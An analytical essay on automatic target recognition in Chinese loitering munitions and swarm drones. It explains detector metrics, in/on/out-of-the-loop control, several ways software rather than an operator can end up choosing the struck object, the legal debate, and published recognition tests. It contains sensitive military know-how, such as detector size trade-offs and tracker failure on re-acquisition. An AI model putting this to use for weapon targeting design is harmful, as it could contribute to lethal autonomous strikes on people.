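# Automatic Target Recognition on Chinese Loitering Munitions and Swarm Drones, and Who Selects the Target

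## Loitering munitions, target recognition and the idea of selection

A loitering munition (in Chinese 巡飞弹, roughly "patrol-flight munition") is a small expendable aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before it dives on a target. Automatic target recognition, or ATR, is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes such as "tank" or "truck". Chinese researchers and arms makers say that small attack drones can combine the two, finding, recognising and homing in on a target with their own cameras and processors. A person still launches the drone, but it is harder to establish whether that person also decides what it hits, because that depends on details that makers rarely publish.

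### A munition that waits

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, place loitering munitions between missiles and drones. A homing missile can follow a target but has very little time or space to search for one. A drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper can search for many hours, but it carries separate missiles and flies home afterwards. A loitering munition is itself the projectile and is destroyed in the attack. Until then it can wait, and on many models the operator can call off the strike.

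The Israeli Harpy, from the 1980s, homes in on radar signals. It was designed to hit radars that an air force knew existed but whose exact position it did not know. Later loitering munitions carry cameras, and some fit into a soldier's backpack. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models that Bode and Watts surveyed can fly for 15 minutes to 6 hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Someone who launches one may therefore know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one, where or when.

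A swarm munition is a loitering munition or attack drone that flies in a group whose members share data about what each has found and divide tasks accordingly. Forty-eight aircraft launched from one truck and controlled by forty-eight people are a salvo if they don't coordinate in this way. Low prices make swarms plausible. Bode and Watts put the American Switchblade 300 at about $50,000 apiece, compared with about $32 million for certain Reapers.

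The Chinese CH-901 is a typical small loitering munition. Its maker, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), now seems to sell it as the FH-901. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists a weight of 9 kilograms, a wingspan of 1.5 metres and a launch tube that works by air pressure. One soldier can carry the weapon and have it ready in under three minutes, according to Army Recognition (2018), which covered it at an arms fair in Jordan. The version in Defense Update's *A New Chinese Loitering Weapon Appears in Thailand* (2022) has a 3.5-kilogram warhead, a day and infrared camera that doubles as the targeting system, and a radio link with a line-of-sight range of 15 kilometres. An operator with a portable control station receives live pictures over the link and can fly the aircraft by hand.

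Vehicles can also carry the CH-901. In *Come see China's new hexacopters and self-detonating drones*, Lin and Singer describe an armoured vehicle with eight CH-901 tubes in Beijing's military museum, and they take the display as official confirmation that the People's Liberation Army uses the weapon. Watts and Bode also describe a twelve-tube launcher from the 2018 Zhuhai air show and a 2020 film of a launcher with room for forty-eight aircraft that look like the CH-901.

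Army Recognition gives the CH-901 a flight time of 40 minutes, Defense Update more than 60, and Watts and Bode 120. Different versions may explain some of the difference. The detection range matters more for the human role, and Army Recognition puts it at a little over 1.5 kilometres. The aircraft covers that distance in 54 seconds at the cruising speed Defense Update gives, 100 kilometres an hour, and in 19 seconds at its diving speed of 288 kilometres an hour. An operator can gain time by letting it circle, but on a direct approach there is less than a minute between detection and impact.

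### From search to impact

Engineers divide an attack into stages, but they do not all use the same divisions. Yu (2022), in *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective*, a review by a radar specialist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, begins by saying that neither academics nor engineers have an agreed definition of ATR, or even of "recognition". Yu cites six steps that run from detection through classification, recognition and identification to an object's characteristics and finally its individual "fingerprint". A coarser division is enough to follow an attack on, say, a column of vehicles on a road.

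During the search, the aircraft flies over the area and its camera sweeps the ground. Detection means finding that an object is there because a patch of the image stands out from its surroundings, such as a road. Classification gives the object's type, for instance a tank. Identification determines which individual tank it is, or which side it belongs to. At lock-on, a tracker (a program that finds the same patch in each new frame) fixes on one object so that the weapon follows it. In the terminal phase, the last part of the flight, the weapon steers onto the object it will hit.

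Yu notes that in a complicated environment a system generally cannot recognise a target as soon as it finds it, and must observe it repeatedly or continuously. In a real attack, smoke or trees may also break the lock. The software then has to find the target again, which engineers call re-acquisition, and it may lock onto a different vehicle.

Either software or a person looking at a screen can perform most of these stages. Identification is the hardest to automate. Bode and Watts, drawing on work from the late 2010s, describe most ATR software as reliable only for large, clearly defined objects such as tanks and radar installations. Telling a fighter from a civilian depends on context that may not be in the image.

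Selection is the choice of which particular object the weapon strikes, and it can happen at different points in the sequence. If an operator marks one tank on the screen, selection happens at lock-on. If the software steers the weapon into the first object that matches its stored description of a tank, classifying the object also selects it. Re-acquisition can later replace the chosen object with another without anyone noticing.

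### How a detector works

Yu recounts that until the early 2000s, engineers mostly decided which features of a target mattered, such as its outline or the way it reflects radar, and wrote programs to measure them. That changed in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet sorted large collections of photographs far better than earlier methods. Networks of this kind learn the features from examples.

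To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A neural network puts those numbers through a long series of simple calculations, whose results depend on millions of adjustable values called weights. To train the network, people draw a box around every object of interest in thousands of images and label each object with its class. A training program then gradually adjusts the weights until the network's output comes close to those boxes and labels.

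The first layers of the network respond to edges and patches of contrast in a new image, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a turret above a track. The network outputs a long list of candidates, each with a rectangle, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards candidates that score below a chosen threshold and merges those that cover the same object, leaving a box labelled, for example, "tank, 0.87". The score ranks the candidates, but boxes scored 0.87 are not necessarily right 87 times in 100. An ordinary detector also has no class for objects its trainers left out. If nobody labelled tractors in training, it will either leave a tractor unmarked or label it as one of the known types.

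Military targets make this harder because suitable images are scarce. Yu calls collecting them a major challenge and often impossible. Engineers therefore add simulated images or start from a network trained for another task. Yu also warns that these networks are difficult to explain, and that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can cause errors.

The size of the aircraft also limits target recognition. The FH-901 weighs 9 kilograms, of which the warhead takes 3.5, leaving 5.5 for the airframe, motor, battery, camera and computer. The computer draws power and gives off heat inside a narrow body. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels and roughly quadruples the computing needed. Designers therefore tend to use small networks and to shrink the image first. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 500 metres of ground, a vehicle 6 metres long spans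 about 23 pixels, or about 8 once the software has shrunk the frame to a width of 640. A bigger computer on the ground could process the full image, but only while the radio link holds. Yu lists this balance between recognition ability and size, weight and power among the problems of taking ATR out of controlled conditions.

### What the scores count

Researchers test a detector on images that were not in its training data, and compare the boxes it draws with those drawn by people. In a test set of 100 tanks and 900 civilian vehicles, for example, the software might label 90 vehicles as tanks, of which 72 are tanks and 18 are civilian vehicles.

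Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, here 72 of 100, or 72%. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, here 72 of 90, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the software reports as targets, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Where the background does not divide into countable objects, engineers may instead count false alarms per image or per square kilometre. All three figures depend on the confidence threshold. At a lower threshold, the software finds more of the tanks but usually also reports more of the civilian vehicles as targets.

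Mean average precision, or mAP, is the usual summary because it does not depend on a single confidence threshold. Suppose an image contains two tanks and the detector returns three "tank" boxes, which in order of confidence are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first correct box and 2 out of 3 at the second. The mean of those two values, 0.83, is the average precision for tanks. If the same calculation gives 0.67 for trucks, the mAP over both classes is 0.75. A box normally counts as right if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Papers call this version mAP50, while mAP50–95 averages the results over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

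These scores measure detection and classification. Unless "enemy tank" and "own tank" are separate classes in the image labels, a correct box around a tank scores the same whichever army owns it.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described in terms of a control loop. Bode and Watts define these terms on a scale based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A person is "in the loop" if they deliberate about a specific target before the attack or choose from a list that the system has generated. A person is "on the loop" if they approve an attack on a target that the system has identified, or have a limited time to veto it. A person is "out of the loop" if the system selects a target using a stored profile and attacks without direct human involvement.

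People use the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Makers advertise most loitering munitions as having a human in the loop. Bode and Watts write that in practice the operator authorises strikes against targets that the system has designated, which is "on the loop" on their own scale.

Stricter usage would not remove the difficulty, because the labels describe a person's power to start or stop an attack, while selection is the choice of which object to attack. If an operator sees one box on the screen and presses "approve", a human authorised the strike but software picked the object. If an operator marks one particular tank and the radio link then fails, the weapon flies on alone with nobody in the loop at impact, even though a human chose the tank. Other arrangements are possible, such as a person setting only an area and a type of target.

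Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2020), and the International Committee of the Red Cross worry that autonomy distances the human decision to use force from its consequences in time, space and understanding. For a loitering munition, this raises the question of who selected the target when a person launched the weapon and software steered it.

Footage of a strike does not show whether an operator or the weapon selected the target, because the dive looks the same either way. In September 2022, CASC showed a film at a forum in Beijing in which an FH-901 hits a tank from above. Asia Times wrote that controllers guided the weapon into the tank. EurAsian Times, reporting on the same film, described loitering munitions in general as completely autonomous weapons that choose their own targets. Majumdar's report for the defence publisher Janes, *China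 demonstrates new UAV capabilities*, notes that Janes could not reach CASC to ask about the weapon's features. Watts and Bode found Chinese media reports that the CH-901 can attack "autonomously", but without technical details. They also found descriptions of live pictures, which suggest that an operator could inspect a target before a strike.

Public evidence comes from several kinds of sources. Chinese researchers publish recognition tests on image sets, and weapon engineers write reviews of their field. Companies produce brochures and file patents, military buyers issue tenders, and state television broadcasts demonstrations. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) describes the Zhuhai air show, whose 2026 edition opens on 7 December, as the only regular event where the public can look closely at Chinese military hardware, especially export models. The war in Ukraine provides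 combat experience with comparable weapons from other countries, and psychologists have run experiments on people who approve a machine's proposals.

China keeps the measured results for its fielded weapons secret. Yu's review does give one figure from a trial with radars already in service, an average accuracy above 85% between 2001 and 2006, but the targets were ships, and Yu considers ATR testing still immature. Watts and Bode call their catalogue of small camera-guided aircraft indicative rather than definite. They could not establish whether the automatic features it lists are in use, or what rules of engagement armies follow when operating the weapons.

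## Four ways the struck object can be chosen

Three canvas-covered trucks of the same model are driving along a road at 36 kilometres an hour, 20 metres apart. A scout has watched soldiers load artillery shells onto the middle one. The other two carry flour. A loitering munition dives towards the road at 80 metres a second, the diving speed of the CH-901, and its radio link fails four seconds before impact.

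An operator launched the weapon to destroy the shells. The operator may or may not have also chosen the truck it hit, depending on which parts of the work the software did.

### Object designation

In object designation, a person marks one object and the weapon follows it. The operator watches the road on a screen, counts the trucks and marks the middle one. They know what the scout reported, and they can see where the truck is and what surrounds it. The software only tracks the marked truck while the weapon steers towards it.

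Once the link fails, the operator can no longer correct the attack or call it off. Depending on its design, the weapon may break off or fly on. If it flies on and the tracker holds, it hits the middle truck because the operator marked that one. Losing the link for the last four seconds did not change the target.

According to its maker's description, which Bode and Watts quote, the Israeli Harop flies itself to a holding area and circles there. The operator then directs it to the target area, picks a target on the video and starts the attack, and can break off and try again with the same aircraft. Bode and Watts count four points at which the operator can exercise control: setting the area, changing the flight path, inspecting the target and calling off the strike. If the link fails during the dive, the operator loses only the last of these. *Warfare* (2026) describes a simpler case, a self-aiming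 rifle that may time the shot itself but will not work until a person has selected the target.

### Approval

In approval, the software proposes an object and a person accepts or rejects it. The software finds all three trucks, scores them 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84 from front to rear, and shows the operator the lead truck with a yes-or-no choice.

If the screen shows a wide picture, the operator can see that the box is around the lead truck, refuse it, and wait for the next proposal. A close-up shows only a truck with a canvas cover, which fits the scout's description as well as either of the others would. With only the close-up, the operator approves, and the weapon hits a truck carrying flour. The software had narrowed three trucks to one before the operator approved the choice. If it had boxed all three and let the operator pick, this would have been object designation with some help in finding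 the trucks.

If the link fails after the operator approves the attack, the failure does not change which truck the weapon hits. If it fails earlier, a weapon that needs approval cannot attack. If the operator has only a veto, no objection can reach the weapon, and it carries on as if the operator had agreed.

Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) links the approval step reported for many loitering munitions to uncertainty about when and where they will strike, and to the number and variety of civilians and civilian objects on the ground. But approval takes time, and Bode and Watts cite a claim by the Polish maker WB Group that one operator can control ten of its Warmate munitions at once. If all ten proposed a target within the same minute, the operator would have six seconds for each.

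### Class assignment

In class assignment, a person sets an area and a type of target, and the weapon picks the object. For example, the operator marks two kilometres of road on a map and enters "truck". They know what kind of object the weapon will attack and roughly where, and they may have good reason to think that trucks on that road belong to the enemy. They do not know how many trucks the weapon will find or which one it will attack.

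The software finds the trucks, ranks them by some rule and attacks the one at the top. It hits the lead truck if the rule is the highest score, but may hit the rear one if the rule is the shortest distance. The link hardly matters because the weapon needs no input from the operator, although a working link might let someone watch and call off the attack. The software chooses the truck when it locks on, perhaps half an hour after the operator last touched the controls.

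The radar-hunting Harpy is the standard example. Paul Scharre, an American analyst quoted by Bode and Watts, says that the person who launches a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar in a general area, and the Harpy itself chooses the radar. Its maker advertises an endurance of nine hours. China is among the countries that bought it. Bode and Watts could not verify whether or when armies use it in this autonomous mode.

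*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that a seeker that detects radar signals has an advantage over a camera. The Harpy recognises its target by the hostile radar signal, which is also the reason for attacking it. A camera-guided weapon has to rely on learned features as proxies for the ones that matter. For example, it can recognise a truck by its shape, but it can't tell whether the truck is carrying shells or flour.

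### Re-acquisition

Re-acquisition, finding a target again after a lost lock, can follow any of the other arrangements. Suppose the operator has marked the middle of three similar trucks on a road, and just after the link fails, trees hide the road from the camera for two seconds. In that time each truck drives 20 metres, so when the road reappears, the rear truck is exactly where the middle one disappeared. A tracker that looks for a similar patch in the same place will lock onto the rear truck. A better tracker will allow for the movement, but it is still predicting where the middle truck went and can still choose the wrong one because all three look alike.

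The operator chose the middle truck, but the software then chose a different object with nobody watching, and the weapon hit that object. Even with a working link, the operator would have had less than two seconds to notice the switch and react.

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, treats tracking as the step that keeps an identification valid until the strike. Norway's military manual, which Sari cites, requires soldiers who lose sight of a person they are attacking to identify that person again. Re-acquisition software has to do the same for the middle truck, using only the camera image.

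A weapon may also switch targets by design. The Israeli company Rafael makes a guided bomb, the SPICE-250, that can recognise targets by itself. In normal use the pilot allocates a target to each bomb. According to Sari's summary of the company's account, the buyer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else, and Rafael might later add automatic selection of a second target. With that addition, the same bomb could work by object designation in one air force and fall back on class assignment in another.

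### Two tests

Two questions help sort these cases. Would a different human decision have changed which object the weapon hit? Did the person have information about that particular object?

The first question, the decision test, needs a tighter wording. A decision not to attack at all cannot count, because not launching the weapon would have spared all three trucks under every arrangement, just as not laying a mine spares whatever would have set it off. Re-acquisition causes a less obvious problem. If the operator had marked the lead truck, the trees would have hidden it too, and the simple tracker would then have locked onto the middle truck. A different decision would have changed which truck the weapon hit, but the operator would have got the wrong truck both times. The better question is whether the weapon would have hit a different object if the person had decided on that object.

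Facts that apply equally to every member of a class do not count for the second question, the information test. "Trucks on this road supply the front" is therefore excluded, since it is a reason to attack any of the three trucks. The scout's report counts because it concerns one truck in particular.

| Arrangement | Truck the weapon hits | Would it have hit another truck if the operator had decided on that one? | Did the operator have information about this truck in particular? |
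|---|---|---|---|
| Object designation, lock holds | Middle | Yes | Yes, from the scout and the live picture |
| Approval from a close-up | Lead | Only if the software had proposed it | A picture, but not enough to tell which truck it was |
| Class assignment, highest score first | Lead | No | No |
| Designation, then re-acquisition of the wrong truck | Rear | No | Yes, enough to have decided against it |

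The last row shows why one test is not enough. The operator had seen the rear truck and rejected it, so they did not lack information. Conversely, an operator who clicks on one of three white dots in a poor infrared picture may hit that dot without knowing anything that distinguishes it from the others. A person fully selected the object only if the answer to both questions is yes.

The tests can also be applied to people other than the operator. Under class assignment, the programmer who wrote the ranking rule influenced which truck the weapon hit, since another rule could have led to another truck, but had never heard of this convoy. The scout knew about the middle truck but had no control over the weapon.

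Hitting the right truck is not enough to pass. Under class assignment, a weapon following a rule that amounts to chance would hit the middle truck one time in three. The strike would destroy the shells and look like a success on film, but the weapon would have hit the same truck even if the operator had wanted a different one.

### Does the weapon only carry out a human choice?

Scharre, a principal author of the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz hold that the human decision is the one that counts, according to an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Gubrud (2015), who disagrees with them. Scharre and Horowitz would rather not use the word "decision" for anything the weapon does. They also point to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. If weapons that old count as autonomous, they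 argue, the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". A 2025 American government paper, quoted by Sari, takes a similar view of missiles that lock on after launch, stating that the operator generally fires when expecting the missile to find the intended target.

This argument works for the middle truck under object designation. For four seconds the weapon steers itself onto an object a person has already picked out, much as a guided missile does. In Sari's view, a missile fired at one preselected target likewise refines its point of impact without choosing between candidates.

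The argument weakens as the number of possible targets grows. Suppose the operator sees a single truck on a road and launches a weapon that will lock onto any truck it finds there. If no other truck arrives, the weapon hits the one the operator had in mind. If two more turn onto the road during the flight, the weapon has three to choose from under the same command. Sari describes a similar shift when an operator widens the search so that the missile may strike any target of a given class within an area. The torpedo has the same weakness, because it follows propeller noise and can follow the wrong propeller. Navies have long accepted this risk, as the torpedo's age shows, but that does not mean the crew chose the ship it hit.

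Gubrud argues that a weapon that searches for its target after launch makes the decision to attack itself. An anti-ship missile approaching an unknown ship has to compare imperfect radar and infrared signals with stored data, calculate a score, and attack if the score is high enough. The threshold has to be below complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. Gubrud's main example is the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which in its maker's promotional film searches for an enemy fleet and picks out one ship without contact with a human decision-maker. Gubrud would call any system autonomous while it operates without further human intervention. If the system does what its operator intended, he thinks this shows only that it has not yet malfunctioned.

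This is convincing for class assignment and for re-acquisition of the wrong truck, where software picks one truck out of three. It goes too far for object designation, because it would class the weapon as autonomous once the link fails, even though the operator had already marked the truck. Gubrud accepts that many existing homing missiles would count as autonomous and suggests exempting some classes of weapon from a ban.

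The same essay has a rule that fits the three trucks better. For weapons that automate most but not all of an attack, Gubrud suggests that a person should have to choose between possible targets and decide whether sensor data show the target selected earlier. Under that rule, the weapon could not have locked onto the rear truck by itself, and with the link down it would have had to break off the attack.

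Bode and Watts, who focus on the search rather than the final dive, argue that launching a munition without a specific target makes it harder to foresee when, where and against whom it will use force. The difficulty grows with the size of the search area and the length of the flight. Any object in the area that matches the stored description could become a target, a risk they compare to the wide-area effects of explosive weapons. They conclude that sensor-based targeting may make human control over particular attacks "more nominal than meaningful".

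This seems to describe class assignment correctly. An operator can form a fair idea of the traffic on two kilometres of road over the next five minutes, but not of the traffic in a whole district over several hours. The description fits object designation less well, because the operator largely removes the uncertainty about the target by marking a truck. Waiting may even help, since half an hour of live video could show people unloading flour. Bode and Watts acknowledge that defenders of the weapons could similarly argue that time in the air may help an operator tell combatants from civilians better than a mortar crew can. They answer that loitering munitions involve more generalised decisions about targets and leave the place of the strike uncertain. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how the operator uses the weapon.

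Another of their concerns is that an autonomous weapon removes a person's option to show mercy or restraint. This applies even to object designation. If the operator selects the middle truck, the link fails, and children then climb onto it, the operator may see them from another drone and still be unable to stop the attack.

In military practice, Sari argues, selection is a process of narrowing down, though both sides of the dispute tend to treat it as a single act. Commanders approve kinds of target, analysts build descriptions of them, someone decides how close a match must be, and then the weapon finds an object that matches. People therefore contribute to selection in this broad sense even when they use a Harpy. But Sari does not think that a decision about a class of target can replace a decision about a particular object. Deciding that rocket launchers are military targets does not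 establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

The distinction has legal consequences. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari reads this duty as applying to the particular object, so nobody can complete it before the weapon has found one. The International Committee of the Red Cross instead expects users to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make in its area and period of operation. Even a careful advance assessment would give the operator in the three-truck example no information about the lead truck in particular.

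A different response is to stop asking for direct control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command, partly to ease the tension between the benefits claimed for autonomy and the reluctance to give up control. An officer who orders soldiers to stop the trucks on a road is responsible for the order, and the soldiers choose which truck to shoot at. Command may therefore be a good model for responsibility under class assignment. But the officer did not select the truck, and if a weapon replaces the soldiers, the weapon makes that choice.

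### Accuracy is a separate question

A detector that correctly labels all three vehicles on this road "truck" has 100% recall and precision, but its output gives no reason to attack the middle truck instead of the others. Higher accuracy makes the weapon less likely to attack a tractor or a bus, but it does not make class assignment a human choice of object.

Some people would give accuracy priority over human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises a 2019 proposal by Cummings that people should decide at the strategic level which targets are lawful, and that designers should ensure that the weapon is more likely than a human to identify and attack the right target. Cummings considers it more ethical to use a system certified in this way, because real human control is so difficult to achieve. If such a weapon did make fewer mistakes than soldiers, that would be a strong argument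 for letting the machine select targets by class assignment, but it would not show that a person had selected them. The United States makes a similar distinction in a submission to the United Nations, which focuses on whether people rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is.

Good recognition does not guarantee that the weapon will strike the object a person chose, either. Under object designation, the software has to keep following the same truck, even after the trees have hidden it. The usual mAP score does not measure this because it is based on the boxes in each image separately. A detector can have a perfect score before and after the trees while the tracker switches from the middle truck to the rear one.

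## Recognition tests published by Chinese researchers

In nearly all the recognition tests that Chinese researchers publish, they train a detector on most of a set of labelled photographs and score it on the rest. Headline scores published between 2019 and 2026 range from about 35% to about 95%. Much of that variation is due to the choice of photographs, so a score means little without a description of them.

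### An army academy and sixteen papers

*Intelligent Target Recognition Method of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Combat Platform* (Lü and Wang, 2019) describes a test at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Forces Academy in Hefei, funded by the army's equipment department. Lü and Wang gathered 40,024 images, mainly of tanks, long-range rocket launchers, ships, self-propelled guns and anti-aircraft guns. Some were taken with drones and the others came from the web. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for checks during training and the remaining 10%, about 4,000 images, for the test.

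Lü and Wang started from YOLOv3, part of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of freely available detectors, which locate and classify objects in a single pass through the network. Two-step detectors were more accurate at the time, but Lü and Wang considered them too slow for a combat drone. They widened the part of the network that extracts features. The average recognition rate on the test images rose from 85.50% to 87.54%, and the time per image from 20 to 25 milliseconds. In their example pictures, standard YOLOv3 misses small targets and in one case labels vegetation near a tank as a tank. The modified network avoids both errors.

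The gain of two points is easier to interpret than the score itself. Lü and Wang define the recognition rate as correct detections divided by all detections, averaged over the classes. This is precision, and missed targets do not affect it. A detector that reported only 10 objects in a set of 100 tanks, 9 of them correctly, would score 90%.

Lü and Wang conclude that a drone with this software could scout and strike enemy units intelligently and so become truly unmanned. Their experiment supports only the recognition part of that claim. It ran on a desktop computer with two graphics cards and did not include tracking or choosing between tanks.

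In *Giving Precision Munitions ‘Eyes’ and a ‘Brain’* (2021), Barker, then a research intern at the American National Defense University, reviewed 16 Chinese papers by military-affiliated and private-sector researchers. Many of the researchers openly stated that they wanted to guide precision munitions. Their software identified military equipment correctly more than 85% of the time. Fast detectors such as YOLO exceeded 80%, but did worse on small targets and on objects close together. One group used satellite and aerial pictures to recognise American military aircraft parked on runways among civilian ones, with about 92% accuracy.

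Averaging these percentages would be a mistake, because "accuracy" can mean precision in one paper and the share of correct labels in another, and because a parked aircraft seen from above is much easier to recognize than a tank under trees.

One of the 16 papers, a 2020 dissertation at the North University of China, deals directly with target selection. Its software sorted objects by type, distance, mobility and ability to attack, and gave each a threat category. Barker puts its average accuracy in the low 90s. Annotators can't outline a threat in an image as they can an object, so this score can only measure agreement with categories that people defined beforehand. In a weapon that works by class assignment, such a ranking could determine which of three trucks it hits.

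Several researchers in Barker's review warned that combat would bring conditions missing from their tests, and some could not find enough images. One student, who wrote that a military image database had too few targets of too few types, had to add pictures from open sources and label them by hand. Barker concluded in 2021 that significant obstacles remained before this research could lead to a munition guided by AI.

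### Tanks and soldiers

Researchers reported recall as well as precision in later tests. Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), from the North Vehicle Research Institute and Beijing University of Technology, trained a small version of YOLO to find armoured vehicles in pictures. It reached 79.65% precision, 69.93% recall and 76.6% mAP50. They judged that this met the basic needs of detecting armoured vehicles on the ground.

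Wang, He and Li (2025), in *A Lightweight Multi-Scale Context Detail Network for Efficient Target Detection*, used images closer to what a loitering munition's camera would capture. The researchers, from the Electromechanical Dynamic Control Laboratory of the Beijing Institute of Technology, assembled 4,616 images of tanks and soldiers from footage of the war in Ukraine and from realistic military simulations. Most are views from drones, and many include smoke, fog, camouflage or targets partly hidden by terrain. They trained the network on 3,231 images and tested it on 924.

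Their detector reached a precision of 86.1%, meaning about one in seven of its detections was wrong, and a recall of 68.1%, meaning it missed nearly a third of the tanks and soldiers. It scored 74.7% on mAP50 and 40.1% on the stricter mAP50–95, which also measures how tightly the boxes fit. YOLO11n, the standard detector they started from, scored 71.5% and 38.2% on those two measures.

Wang and colleagues wanted a network that was accurate and small enough for a drone's computer. Theirs has 2.22 million weights, while the feature-extracting part of Lü and Wang's 2019 network alone had about 48 million. Usable networks became much smaller over those six years, but the two tests used different images and different scores, so they do not show whether recognition improved.

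Wang and colleagues state that their research serves only humanitarian and civilian purposes such as search and rescue, and they acknowledge that others could use it differently. They also describe the network as well suited to "tactical deployment". The paper does not link the network to a particular weapon, but the training images contain tanks and soldiers. A rescue service would have to retrain the network before it could find, for example, a hiker or a flooded car.

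### The gap between private image sets and VisDrone

Each group collects its own military images, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whose detector is better. A shared set of images solves this problem, and the usual one for drones is VisDrone, which a team at Tianjin University compiled from pictures and video shot by drones. The 2019 edition has about 10,000 still images with ten non-military classes, including pedestrians, cars, vans, trucks, buses and two kinds of tricycle.

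Many of the researchers who use VisDrone have no evident link to weapons. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), for example, work at a laboratory for solar energy and energy storage at Hubei University of Technology, and they intend their detector for city management and self-driving cars. *Aero-YOLO26*, published in October 2026, presents the detector in two sizes. On VisDrone, the smaller version scored an mAP50 of 38.2% and the larger 44.1%. The smaller version had a precision of 50.0% and a recall of 39.5%, so half of its detections were wrong and it missed about six in ten objects.

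Progress on VisDrone often means getting a similar score from a smaller network. In *A lightweight UAV target detection algorithm based on improved YOLOv8s model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Dalian University removed 37.9% of a standard detector's weights, and average precision rose by 0.2 points. They counted this as a success because a drone has little computing power to spare.

Larger systems do better. *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms* (Huang, Zhang and Weng, 2025), a review of recognition with visible-light and infrared cameras on aircraft, lists results from the VisDrone competition up to 2021. The best entry, which did not have to fit inside a small drone, reached an mAP50 of 65.3% and 39.4% on the stricter measure. A comparison with the small detectors of 2025 and 2026 can only be rough, because researchers test on different parts of VisDrone.

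These figures are far below those from private image sets. Two of the groups tested on both kinds, and each also tested the standard detector it had started from:

| Detector | mAP50 on the group's own images | mAP50 on VisDrone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLO11n, tested by Wang and colleagues | 71.5% | 33.7% |
| Modified detector of Wang and colleagues | 74.7% | 34.8% |
| Standard YOLO26n, tested by Feng and colleagues | 71.9% | about 34% |
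| Modified detector of Feng and colleagues | 90.8% | 38.2% or 44.1%, depending on size |

The standard detectors lose about as much as Wang and colleagues' modified one, so the gap comes mainly from the images and labels, not from a peculiarity of the new design.

The number of classes is part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues' own dataset has two classes that look nothing alike, while VisDrone has ten, some of which are easy to confuse, such as tricycles with and without awnings. Since mAP is an average over classes, a few hard ones lower the overall score.

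Object size and crowding also affect detection. Feng and colleagues describe VisDrone as dense, with large differences in scale and some images in bad weather or poor light. They took their own 2,355 pictures from only 30 to 60 metres above streets and campuses. These pictures average fewer than eight labelled objects each, and the objects are spread out. They labelled an object only if more than half of it was visible, so missing a car that was mostly under a tree did not lower the detector's score.

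Some of the class scores are also based on few examples. Feng and colleagues' detector scored 96.2% on buses, but the collection contains only 118 buses. If they are spread evenly across the images, about 26 are in the test images.

Test scores can also be inflated when researchers cut up their own footage, because two frames from the same second of video are almost identical. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the detector is tested on a scene it was trained on. Feng and colleagues guarded against this by keeping each sequence of pictures together. Lü and Wang give only the proportions of their split, and Wang and colleagues give only the number of images in each part, so readers can't check whether their scores are inflated in this way.

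VisDrone is not necessarily a better measure of a weapon's performance than the private sets. A tank is bigger and more distinctive than a tricycle, and detecting two military classes is easier than detecting ten civilian ones. The private sets show the kinds of targets a weapon would look for in war, but VisDrone is closer to wartime conditions in the size of its objects and the clutter around them. A score of 75% for tanks and soldiers is good evidence that the detector can find them in images like those in the test collection.

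### From stored pictures to a drone in flight

Most of these tests were done only in the laboratory. Feng and colleagues used a laptop, and Wang and colleagues used a desktop graphics card. Wang's team write that they lacked the resources to try their network on small computers that a drone can carry. Citing earlier studies, they argue that a network with so few weights and calculations should run in real time on such computers. They also mention "field tests" with camouflaged targets and distant people, but report no data from them.

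Speeds from such tests also require careful interpretation. Ma and colleagues measured theirs with 16 images at a time. Batching raises the number of images processed per second, but a drone's camera delivers one frame after another, and the delay between a frame and its result is what matters in an attack.

In *Real-Time Intelligent Detection Algorithm for Ship Targets* (2026), Liu, Fu and colleagues put their detector on a drone. They are from Changchun University of Science and Technology, the company Jilin Dongguang Group, and an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their system is a large surveillance camera. Each black-and-white image it takes from 5,000 metres up covers a strip of sea 6 kilometres wide, at about 19 centimetres per pixel, and takes up 300 megabytes. The software cuts the full-resolution image into 330 tiles and searches each one on an RK3588, a processor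 from the Chinese company Rockchip.

The detector did very well on stored images. Liu and colleagues collected 50,454 pictures with 232,192 labelled ships and tested the detector on 7,568 of the pictures. Its mAP50 was 94.55%, compared with 93.15% for the standard detector. It scored 97.1% on cargo ships and 86.6% on fishing boats, which are usually the smallest vessels.

In the flight test, the drone took 3,850 images of the sea. Vessels appeared in 200 of them, and the software detected them correctly in 179, a per-image recall of 89.5%. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they counted an image with two ships if the software found only one.

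They also give no false-alarm figure for the other 3,650 images. If the software had reported a ship in 1% of these empty images, it would have raised about 37 false alarms alongside the 179 correct detections. At 5%, it would have raised about 183, more than the number of correct detections. These rates are hypothetical, and the published result is compatible with either of them or with no false alarms at all.

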